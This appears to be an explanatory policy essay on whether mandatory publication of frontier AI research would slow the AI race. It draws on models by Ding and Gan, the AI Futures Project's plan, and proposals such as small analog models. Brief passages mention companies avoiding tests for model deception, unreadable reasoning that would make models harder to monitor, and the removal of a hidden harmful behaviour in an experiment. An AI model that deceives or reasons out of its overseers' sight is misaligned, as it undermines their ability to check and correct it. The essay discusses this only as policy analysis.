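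An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. Disclosure made companies 137% more likely to fix a flaw, and immediate disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. Companies fixed severe flaws faster, but were slower when CERT/CC had not handled the report. This might mean that a trusted intermediary helps whether or not the public knows about the flaw.

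The blog Shape of Code (2016) reanalysed the data and questioned whether public disclosure speeds up repairs. It plotted how long flaws went unfixed after public disclosure and after disclosure to the company alone. Such a plot can mislead if the two groups of flaws differ, for example in severity, but the reanalysis is still a reason to treat the 29-day estimate with caution. The data are also old, covering 2001 to 2003, and a faster fix does not show that customers suffered fewer attacks.

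If the effect is real, AI companies should respond in the same way when outsiders publish a fault in a particular model. Customers would know which company was responsible, and that company could not blame anyone else for a delay. A fault in a published training recipe that every company uses would put much less pressure on any one of them. Companies neglected shared code for a similar reason before Heartbleed.

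### How a warning can speed up a rival

When an AI company warns the public about a danger, it may also reveal how advanced its research is. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The announcement alerted defenders to flaws they needed to fix, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model capable of finding them.

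Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can publish it or stay silent. A warning contains no technical instructions and no test scores. But advanced laboratories find dangers more often than others do, so a rival can infer that the sender is probably ahead. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, compared with 10% of those without one. After a warning,

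rival's gain from speeding up = 10 × chance that the sender is advanced − 6

The rival gains 10 by catching up with an advanced laboratory, and the costs and risks of hurrying come to 6. It therefore speeds up if it thinks its chance of that gain is above 60%.

An advanced laboratory loses 3 if the rival speeds up, while a less advanced one loses 1. Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often, and the rival knows this. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories might stay silent that most warnings would come from less advanced ones, and speeding up would no longer benefit the rival. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after some warnings, and a warning is exactly 60% likely to come from an advanced laboratory.

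If a government rewards laboratories for publishing warnings, more of them report, including advanced ones. This gives the rival more reason to speed up, and it does so more often. The extra racing discourages just enough advanced laboratories from reporting to bring the chance back to 60%. An official who looked only at the warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories, and could miss the extra racing. The table follows Ding's numbers.

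| Reward for a warning | Dangerous findings that laboratories publish | Warnings that make the rival speed up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

Without a reward, voluntary warnings always reduce accidents in this model. A laboratory publishes a warning only if the protection is worth more to it than the harm from a faster rival, and it suffers from the same accidents as everyone else. A moderate reward helps because it leads laboratories to publish findings they would otherwise have kept to themselves, but a large one does harm because it leads them to publish warnings that mainly speed up the rival.

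Laboratories can also be allowed to report confidentially to the people who can fix the problem. Suppose either kind of report earns a reward of 3.25, but confidential reports reach fewer defenders and give two-thirds as much protection. The rival then speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%. Laboratories report about 32% of dangerous findings, up from 21%, and accident risk falls by 0.159 points, more than six times as much as before.

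Racing falls because advanced laboratories can now choose between public and confidential warnings. They gain 0.25 more from a public warning because it protects more people, but they lose 3 if the rival speeds up. They are indifferent between the two when the rival speeds up with probability 0.25/3, or about 8%. If the rival sped up more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories that were not ahead, and the rival would gain nothing by speeding up in response.

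Compulsory reporting would stop firms from withholding dangerous findings, but its effect on racing depends on who sees the reports. If every dangerous finding became public, there would be a 70% chance that the firm reporting it was advanced, and its rival would speed up every time. With Ding's numbers, this would raise accident risk by 0.2 points. Compulsory confidential reports would lower accident risk by 0.4 points if nothing leaked.

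The figures depend on assumptions that might not hold for AI. If defenders' repairs reduced accidents by more than racing added, every warning would make people safer. If the sender were too far ahead to catch, the news might discourage the rival instead. Real announcements also often include test scores, which reveal progress directly. OpenAI expanded a programme that gave security researchers access to its models soon after Anthropic's announcement, but the programme had existed since February, and Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether OpenAI also changed its release plans. Companies do sometimes respond quickly to signs of a competitor's progress. OpenAI has said that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough.

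If all research were public, competitors would already know how advanced a laboratory was, so a warning would reveal little more. The laboratory would have one less reason to hide dangerous findings, but its competitors would always have the information that, in Ding's model, makes them speed up.

### Tests with embarrassing results

A company that has to publish every test result may decide to run fewer tests. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious fault. Repairing the fault before release would save the company $20 million. If it can keep the result private, the test is worth

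0.2 × $20 million − $2 million = $2 million

If publication would cost it another $15 million in bad press and lost customers whenever the test found a fault, the value becomes

0.2 × ($20 million − $15 million) − $2 million = −$1 million

The company is then better off not looking. For the same reason, total research transparency could discourage companies from studying deception or other misbehaviour by their own models. They might favour tests their models were likely to pass.

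Economists have a standard argument for why firms would voluntarily reveal even bad news. If a restaurant with an A grade displays it, customers assume that a restaurant displaying no grade has something to hide, so restaurants with a B display theirs too. The argument holds when firms already know their results and can prove them cheaply. But a company that has never run a test can truthfully say that it doesn't know the result, and customers may not realise that it chose not to find out.

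A rule could remove this excuse by requiring particular tests and making companies publish the results. An outside evaluator could run the tests, so that the company could not pick the easiest version. Full visibility might also help, because outsiders could see which tests a company had skipped and might run some themselves if they had access to the model. But a list of compulsory tests covers only known dangers. Researchers find new ones by following up odd results, and they may be less willing to do that if the press reports every early, possibly mistaken, finding.

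Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator should hold confidential records of all evaluations while companies continue to publish warnings voluntarily. Whoever held the records could then see what a company had found but not reported. A company would still have some reason to avoid bad results, since a regulator could delay its product, but it would not lose customers over every finding.

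### Paying for safety research that others can use

Publishing safety research reduces what a company gains from doing it, but lets every company use the results. Trout expects companies to do too little of this research even without a publication rule, because the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to others. The shortfall should be worst for exploratory work, such as designing systems whose safety researchers can prove mathematically. Companies have more reason to refine techniques they already use, since small improvements help their next product.

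Suppose a safety method gives no company a lead but prevents accidents, saving each of five companies 50 cents for every dollar spent on finding it. A company that pays for the research by itself gets back half its money, although the five together save $2.50, more than the $1.50 return on computing power in the earlier illustration. They could split the cost, but each would be tempted to let the others pay, as OpenSSL's users did.

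The case for publishing safety research is therefore strongest when someone other than the inventing company pays for much of it. Trout considers public grants essential. An insurer owned by the AI companies could also do the research, because it would save money on claims whenever any of them became safer. Without such funding, requiring companies to publish their safety methods would spread existing ones but give companies less reason to look for more. Some would still look, because a serious accident at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company benefits when its competitors avoid one.

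A government could try to limit a publication requirement to safety methods, so that competitors would not get the rest of a company's research, but many methods improve both safety and capabilities. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model better behaved and also more useful to customers. Companies would have a reason to classify their most profitable techniques as capability research, and a regulator would need to understand those techniques well to challenge the classification.

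## Would publishing all frontier AI research slow the race?

The AI Futures Project expects total research transparency to slow the race, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors can use the same day. A rule covering all research would also avoid arguments about which methods count as safety.

### What would be public

The plan would separate the data centres that run finished models for customers from those where companies develop new models. American and Chinese monitoring devices would record everything the companies did in the research centres. The public could see code, documentation, experiments, prompts and models' written reasoning. Model weights, some training data and some settings would go into a sealed database that no human, including the company's own researchers, could open. Anyone could rent chips in the research centres and run experiments on half-trained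 models.

To keep the weights from leaking, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and copy everything that leaves to a public database. The limit alone would not protect a present-day model for long, because a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two million megabytes, which could be sent out in 23 days. The public copy is probably the stronger protection, since somebody should notice three weeks of unexplained data.

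The AI Futures Project also considers three more restrictive arrangements. The percentages are its guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak, and it calls them very rough.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research centres | Algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' redacted reports, finished models, and researchers going home | 47% |
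| Algorithmic security | Finished models only, while researchers and auditors stay inside | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale research stops | No estimate |

Even total research transparency shares well under 100% of a company's progress, because some of it consists of huge datasets that are hard to copy. Under filtered transparency, almost half of that progress leaks because people remember what they worked on. But those leaks would take time and might reach only some competitors, so a company could still profit from being first.

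The AI Futures Project recommends publication mainly for reasons other than slowing the race. Its main reason is that governments and companies would make better decisions if outside experts could check the evidence, and its second is that publication would make it harder for both to abuse their power.

### Why companies might stop racing

The group argues that better algorithms are AI companies' main competitive advantage, so companies would have much less reason to race for them if everyone could use them. It gives the example of reasoning that humans cannot read. Current models mostly reason in ordinary language, which lets people look for signs of misbehaviour. A model that reasoned in long lists of numbers might be more capable, but it would be much harder to monitor. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, yet each company has a reason to work on unreadable reasoning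 in case a competitor develops it first.

If all research were public, a company could choose not to develop a method that would make its models harder to monitor, because it would see any competitor making a serious attempt. Developing the method would also give the company no lasting lead. If only government auditors could see the research, the company would again have a reason to pursue the method, and a reason to persuade the auditors that it was harmless.

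The argument that publishing research would slow the race is strongest for methods, because companies could still race by buying chips. The AI Futures Project's plan therefore also limits the race directly. In an interview posted by Rodriguez and Cox, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo says the plan's first principle is buying time and its second is total research transparency.

In the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. They would also restrict progress in algorithms and try to get most improvements from more computing power, because governments can count chips but cannot make people forget an algorithm. Publication is a second safeguard in case these limits are not enough, so the slow progress in the plan's scenario is not a forecast of what publication alone would achieve.

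### Gan's model of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies publication without those limits. Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Danger grows as models become more capable but falls as safety researchers learn more, so going slowly gives them time to catch up. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the future profits of all three. Each company tries to maximise

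expected payoff = S · e^(−rT) · (prize × chance of winning + B)

S is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, T is the number of months the company takes to finish, r is how much it discounts each month of waiting, and B is what it would be worth even if it lost. Finishing earlier improves its odds of winning the prize, which is commercial leadership:

chance of winning = e^(−κT) / (sum of e^(−κT) for all the companies)

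The number κ (kappa) measures how much a head start matters. If κ is zero, the winner is random, and if it is very large, whoever finishes first almost certainly wins.

Now suppose a company considers taking one more month. It should wait only if the delay reduces the total danger by enough. With N companies, the required reduction is

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

where π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The required reduction for three companies is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If the three acted together, they would wait for any reduction above 0.25%.

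The difference has two causes. The 7.5% arises because a company that waits alone makes its competitors more likely to win the prize, whereas a delay by all three leaves everyone's odds unchanged. One company's delay also removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would, so its required reduction includes 3r instead of r.

Instant publication removes both reasons to race. Every finding reaches all three companies at once, so extra research by one company brings everyone's finishing date forward equally and changes nobody's odds. A company also no longer gets the full benefit of its speed while adding only a third of the danger. It now contributes a third of the three companies' combined speedup and a third of their combined danger, so it weighs speed against danger exactly as the three would if they decided jointly. The required reduction falls to 0.25%.

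| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies race, but a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three companies work separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Companies coordinate, or publish everything instantly | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
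| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ to make the companies in the model race at that speed. The model shows how much companies would slow down if a prize for speed drove them. It does not show that real companies are racing for that reason, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

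### How long a head start matters

Even with immediate publication, competitors would need time to test a discovery and build it into their next model. With Gan's κ, a head start of three months multiplies a company's odds against each competitor by e^(0.075 × 3), or 1.25. Its chance of beating two equally advanced competitors rises from 33% to 39%. A year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5 and raises the chance to 55%.

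In Gan's example, the prize is worth three times what a losing company keeps. A three-month head start would therefore raise a company's expected payoff by about 8%, and a one-year head start by about 33%, before counting any added danger. Publishing after three months would remove much, but not all, of the reward for getting ahead.

A three-month lead might also be worth more than this near the end of the race. In Gan's model, AI speeds up AI research, so the companies take 15 months to get halfway through the range of capabilities and only 3 months to cover the rest. The formula for winning the prize measures a lead in months, so a three-month lead has the same value whether it represents a small improvement or half of the whole range.

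Incomplete publication would have a similar effect to delay. The AI Futures Project guesses that about a third of algorithmic progress would not leak even under total research transparency, and companies could still compete on that third. In the table, halving the importance of a head start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, while instant and complete publication would reduce it to 6%.

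Publication would also help weaker companies catch up. The AI Futures Project welcomes this because it would keep one company or country from becoming too powerful. But in Gan's model, adding a fourth competitor makes everyone race harder unless publication is complete. Requiring only partial publication could therefore bring in new competitors while leaving them a prize to race for.

### If companies do not fear the danger

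Companies in Gan's model slow down because they are afraid of a catastrophe. Publication removes the reasons to ignore that fear, but it cannot create the fear. Gan measures danger as a total hazard, H, where

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

At racing speed, a one-month delay removes about 6% of H. If the companies put the chance of catastrophe at 75%, H is 1.39 and the delay removes about 8.3 percentage points of hazard. At 5%, H is 0.05 and the delay removes 0.31 points, barely more than the 0.25 needed for them to slow down under instant publication, so they would slow down only a little. Below about 4%, they would not slow down at all.

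That threshold would be higher if investors were less patient. Gan's discount rate comes to 3% a year. Investors who wanted a 12% annual return would push companies to keep racing unless they thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 15%. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at only 5–10%.

Companies that don't fear a catastrophe might even finish sooner if everyone published. Gan assumes that pooling three companies' research gives the average of their efforts, so sharing speeds up progress only if the companies do more research. If their work instead added up without overlapping, Gan's formula for finishing dates implies that three companies that kept using half of their computing power for capabilities would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18. Companies could cancel out this speedup by each doing less research, but only those that feared a catastrophe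 would have a reason to.

Gan also leaves out the cost of research itself, counting only its effect on timing and danger. In reality, a company would pay the full cost of research that helped everyone. Suppose bringing the shared finishing date forward by a month raises a company's expected payoff by 0.25%, and the research costs it 0.15% of that payoff. It would do the research only if the added danger lowered its expected payoff by less than 0.10%. If the three companies split the cost, each would pay 0.05% and accept a loss of up to 0.20% from the added danger. Companies would therefore go even more slowly under publication than if they coordinated, for the same reason that economists expect copying to discourage research. But they would also have less reason to pay for safety research, which Gan holds fixed at 5% of computing power.

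### Would openness make the race closer?

An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), reached the opposite conclusion. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each team could gain speed by giving up safety. They found that the danger could increase if more teams joined or if teams knew how capable the others were.

A simple model with two teams shows why. Each team's speed is its capability minus its chosen level of safety, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the faster team wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level. If each team thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability, because any more could let the other team win. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is therefore 70%. If publication cut the lead to 0.1, the chance would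 rise to 90%.

Bostrom's worry a year later, that openness would leave nobody enough of a lead to afford slow safety measures, follows the same logic.

One reply is that publication would shrink the prize as well as the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner takes everything, however close the race was, whereas in Gan's model, instant publication means that nobody can win by going faster, so a close race is no more dangerous than a distant one. Which view is right depends on what a company could still gain by finishing first after everything was public. If it would win most of the customers, or could train the next model sooner because it had more chips, Bostrom's worry would still apply.

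Publication would also make safety rules easier to enforce. A company with close competitors can run a slow safety test without fear of falling behind if it knows that everyone else is running it too. Planned Obsolescence points out that researchers at rival companies would be especially good at noticing violations, since they have the expertise and a strong incentive to report them. But somebody would still have to set and enforce the rules.

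### An experiment with two players

People may also take more risks when they can see that they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people compete in pairs as companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but might lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

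Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern in the researchers' later analysis was that players tended to copy unsafe behaviour. For a player who was level and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80%.

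The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose unsafely is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The study's title therefore overstates its results.

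All the players could see their opponent's moves and progress, so the experiment could not show whether hiding them would have made the race safer. It does suggest that openness could do harm by letting companies copy a competitor's risky behaviour as soon as they see it. Similarly, in Ding's model of safety warnings, news of a competitor's progress can make a company speed up.

However, players in the experiment could catch up only by taking risks. Under total research transparency, a company that had fallen behind could also catch up by using the leader's methods. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risks. Companies might be less willing to copy risky behaviour if they thought a catastrophe could destroy them all.

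### Sharing less than everything

Several narrower proposals would let companies keep more of their secrets. One of them, internal model transparency, targets the use of AI to speed up AI research. Once a company started using a new model internally, it would have to offer the model to researchers at competing companies.

Suppose one company has the best coding model and another has the best scientific data. Today, the first company can use its coding model to build a better science model than the second. If both could use the coding model, the second would probably build the better science model, because only it would have the data. Companies would then have more reason to let others pay to build models that automate AI research.

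The proposal's author expects publishing all frontier research to speed up AI progress in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again. The author also notes that companies would keep building good coding models because they earn a lot of money. A regulator would have to stop companies from giving competitors weakened versions of these models or charging absurd prices for them. Competitors could also train their own models on the outputs of the ones they were given, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing, so a company might lose more than the advantage of having a better research tool.

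Compliance should be easier to check than under total research transparency, because a regulator would only need to know which models a company used internally and whether competitors could use them too. The rule could also start with American companies alone, although Chinese developers could then automate their research without sharing the results.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that companies release a small "analog" of each frontier model one to three months after launch. It would have 0.5–5% as many weights, and the company would train it on the same data and then on the large model's outputs. Outsiders could look for safety problems in the small model and test repairs that might also work on the large one. Companies could keep details such as their optimizers secret.

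They estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000, or 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This is probably too low if the analog must use all the same data, because training cost grows roughly in proportion to a model's size. At 0.5–5% of the training cost of a $100 million frontier model, an analog would cost $500,000 to $5 million, which is still small for a large company.

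Repairs to an analog are less certain to work on the full model. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers removed a hidden harmful behaviour from a model with 500 million weights and transferred the repair to one with 3 billion. The behaviour then appeared less than 5% of the time, down from almost 100%. But the larger model was only six times the size of the smaller one, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours might appear only in the largest models.

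Analogs would do little to reduce the reward for racing, because companies could keep their best methods secret. Upadhyay and colleagues expect the proposal to speed up innovation, which they count as an advantage. It suits someone who wants more outside safety research without slower progress.

Safety audits would not end the race in Gan's model either. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would partly offset the benefit by using 75% of their computing power for capabilities instead of 50%. If they did the same amount of safety research but also coordinated their pace, the chance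 would be 4%.

### Secret projects and foreign rivals

People building AI in secret could also read published research. The AI Futures Project considers this the main disadvantage of total research transparency compared with the two arrangements that keep research behind a security boundary. It accepts the risk because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and because it thinks keeping algorithms from well-resourced spies would be extremely difficult anyway.

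The plan relies on controlling chips to keep secret projects small. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the plan's text, reports the group's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

That decade depends on how quickly published algorithms improve. The hidden chips would have about one sixty-seventh of the total computing power. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, the hidden chips could do in about four years what all the chips together could do at the start. Some of the largest gains from better methods need a lot of computing power, so a small project would benefit less. Even so, publication and chip controls would not be enough without limits on progress in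 algorithms.

Foreign companies would be a larger problem if only one country adopted the rule. Gan's result applies to a group of companies that all publish and does not account for foreign rivals. If American companies had to publish and Chinese ones did not, Chinese developers could use American methods without sharing their own. American companies would gain little by racing each other for new methods, but they and their government might still race China on chips and data. Planned Obsolescence predicts that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China under the rule. The rest of the lead comes from having more chips, which the AI Futures Project's plan would also restrict.

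The plan therefore needs China to agree. The AI Futures Project thinks it would, because China is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. The essay *AI 2040* questions this. It puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other things. A confident Chinese government might not find an eight-month lead threatening enough to justify opening its data centres to American inspectors. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That may be true, but the two sides would then want a deal at different times.

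### Misuse of published methods

Criminals and terrorists could also read the research. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains when publication helps attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. It helps defenders most when a good defence exists and people can adopt it easily.

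Software flaws are often safe to publish because a company can write a fix in weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Other kinds of weakness can be harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to stop using master keys, which was expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers cannot assume publishing will help defenders as much as it often does in computer security.

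Under total research transparency, firms would publish their methods but not their model weights, so an attacker who read a training recipe would still need the chips and data to use it. The need for chips and data would stop most criminals from building a frontier model, but they could still use cheaper methods, such as a new way to improve a model whose weights are already public. The best of those models are close enough to the frontier that a cheap improvement could be dangerous if misused.

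Secrecy offers limited protection when others can easily repeat the work. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and two master's students built and published their own version. Repeating frontier research now costs far more, so secrecy could delay attackers for longer, though many secrets would still leak within months. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers deciding whether to publish consider what would happen if the whole field followed the same policy, instead of assuming that someone else will publish anyway. A rule requiring all frontier research to be published would take that decision away from researchers.

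### Checking that everything is public

Companies would have a strong reason to withhold their best ideas, because in Gan's model a company regains an advantage by doing private research alongside a shared pool. Patent holders and drug companies often disclosed less than the law required, and a company with a valuable training method would have far more to lose by disclosing it.

The AI Futures Project proposes having monitoring devices record the research directly, so that nobody has to trust a company's own account. Any large experiment in a monitored data centre would leave a record. Members of the public could ask AI systems to search the records, and a company trying to cheat could not predict which searches they would run. This should work better than a small team of auditors, who could examine only part of the material.

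The records would still miss conversations outside the data centre and small experiments on privately owned chips. A researcher could work out an idea at home, tell a few colleagues and wait to test it until the company was ready to train its next model. Competitors would see the test but would be weeks or months behind in understanding it. A company could also hide an important change among thousands of unimportant ones. The remaining secrets would probably be small ideas that take little compute to test, and some of those are very valuable.

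Someone would also have to decide what to do about dangerous research once everyone could see it. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release, which could make earlier safety tests unreliable. Chinese regulators think the method is fine and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040* objects that this is not a decision procedure, and that countries would hesitate to sign a deal without knowing how it would settle disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that arguing with good information would still be better than the current situation, and invited suggestions for a better procedure.

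Another objection, from the AI policy researcher Séb Krier, is that under the plan "a cadre of elites decides which research directions are permissible" (quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*). The AI Futures Project answers that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research, and that the public could see the evidence behind each ban. That evidence would make a bad ban easier to challenge, but it would not give objectors any power to overturn it.
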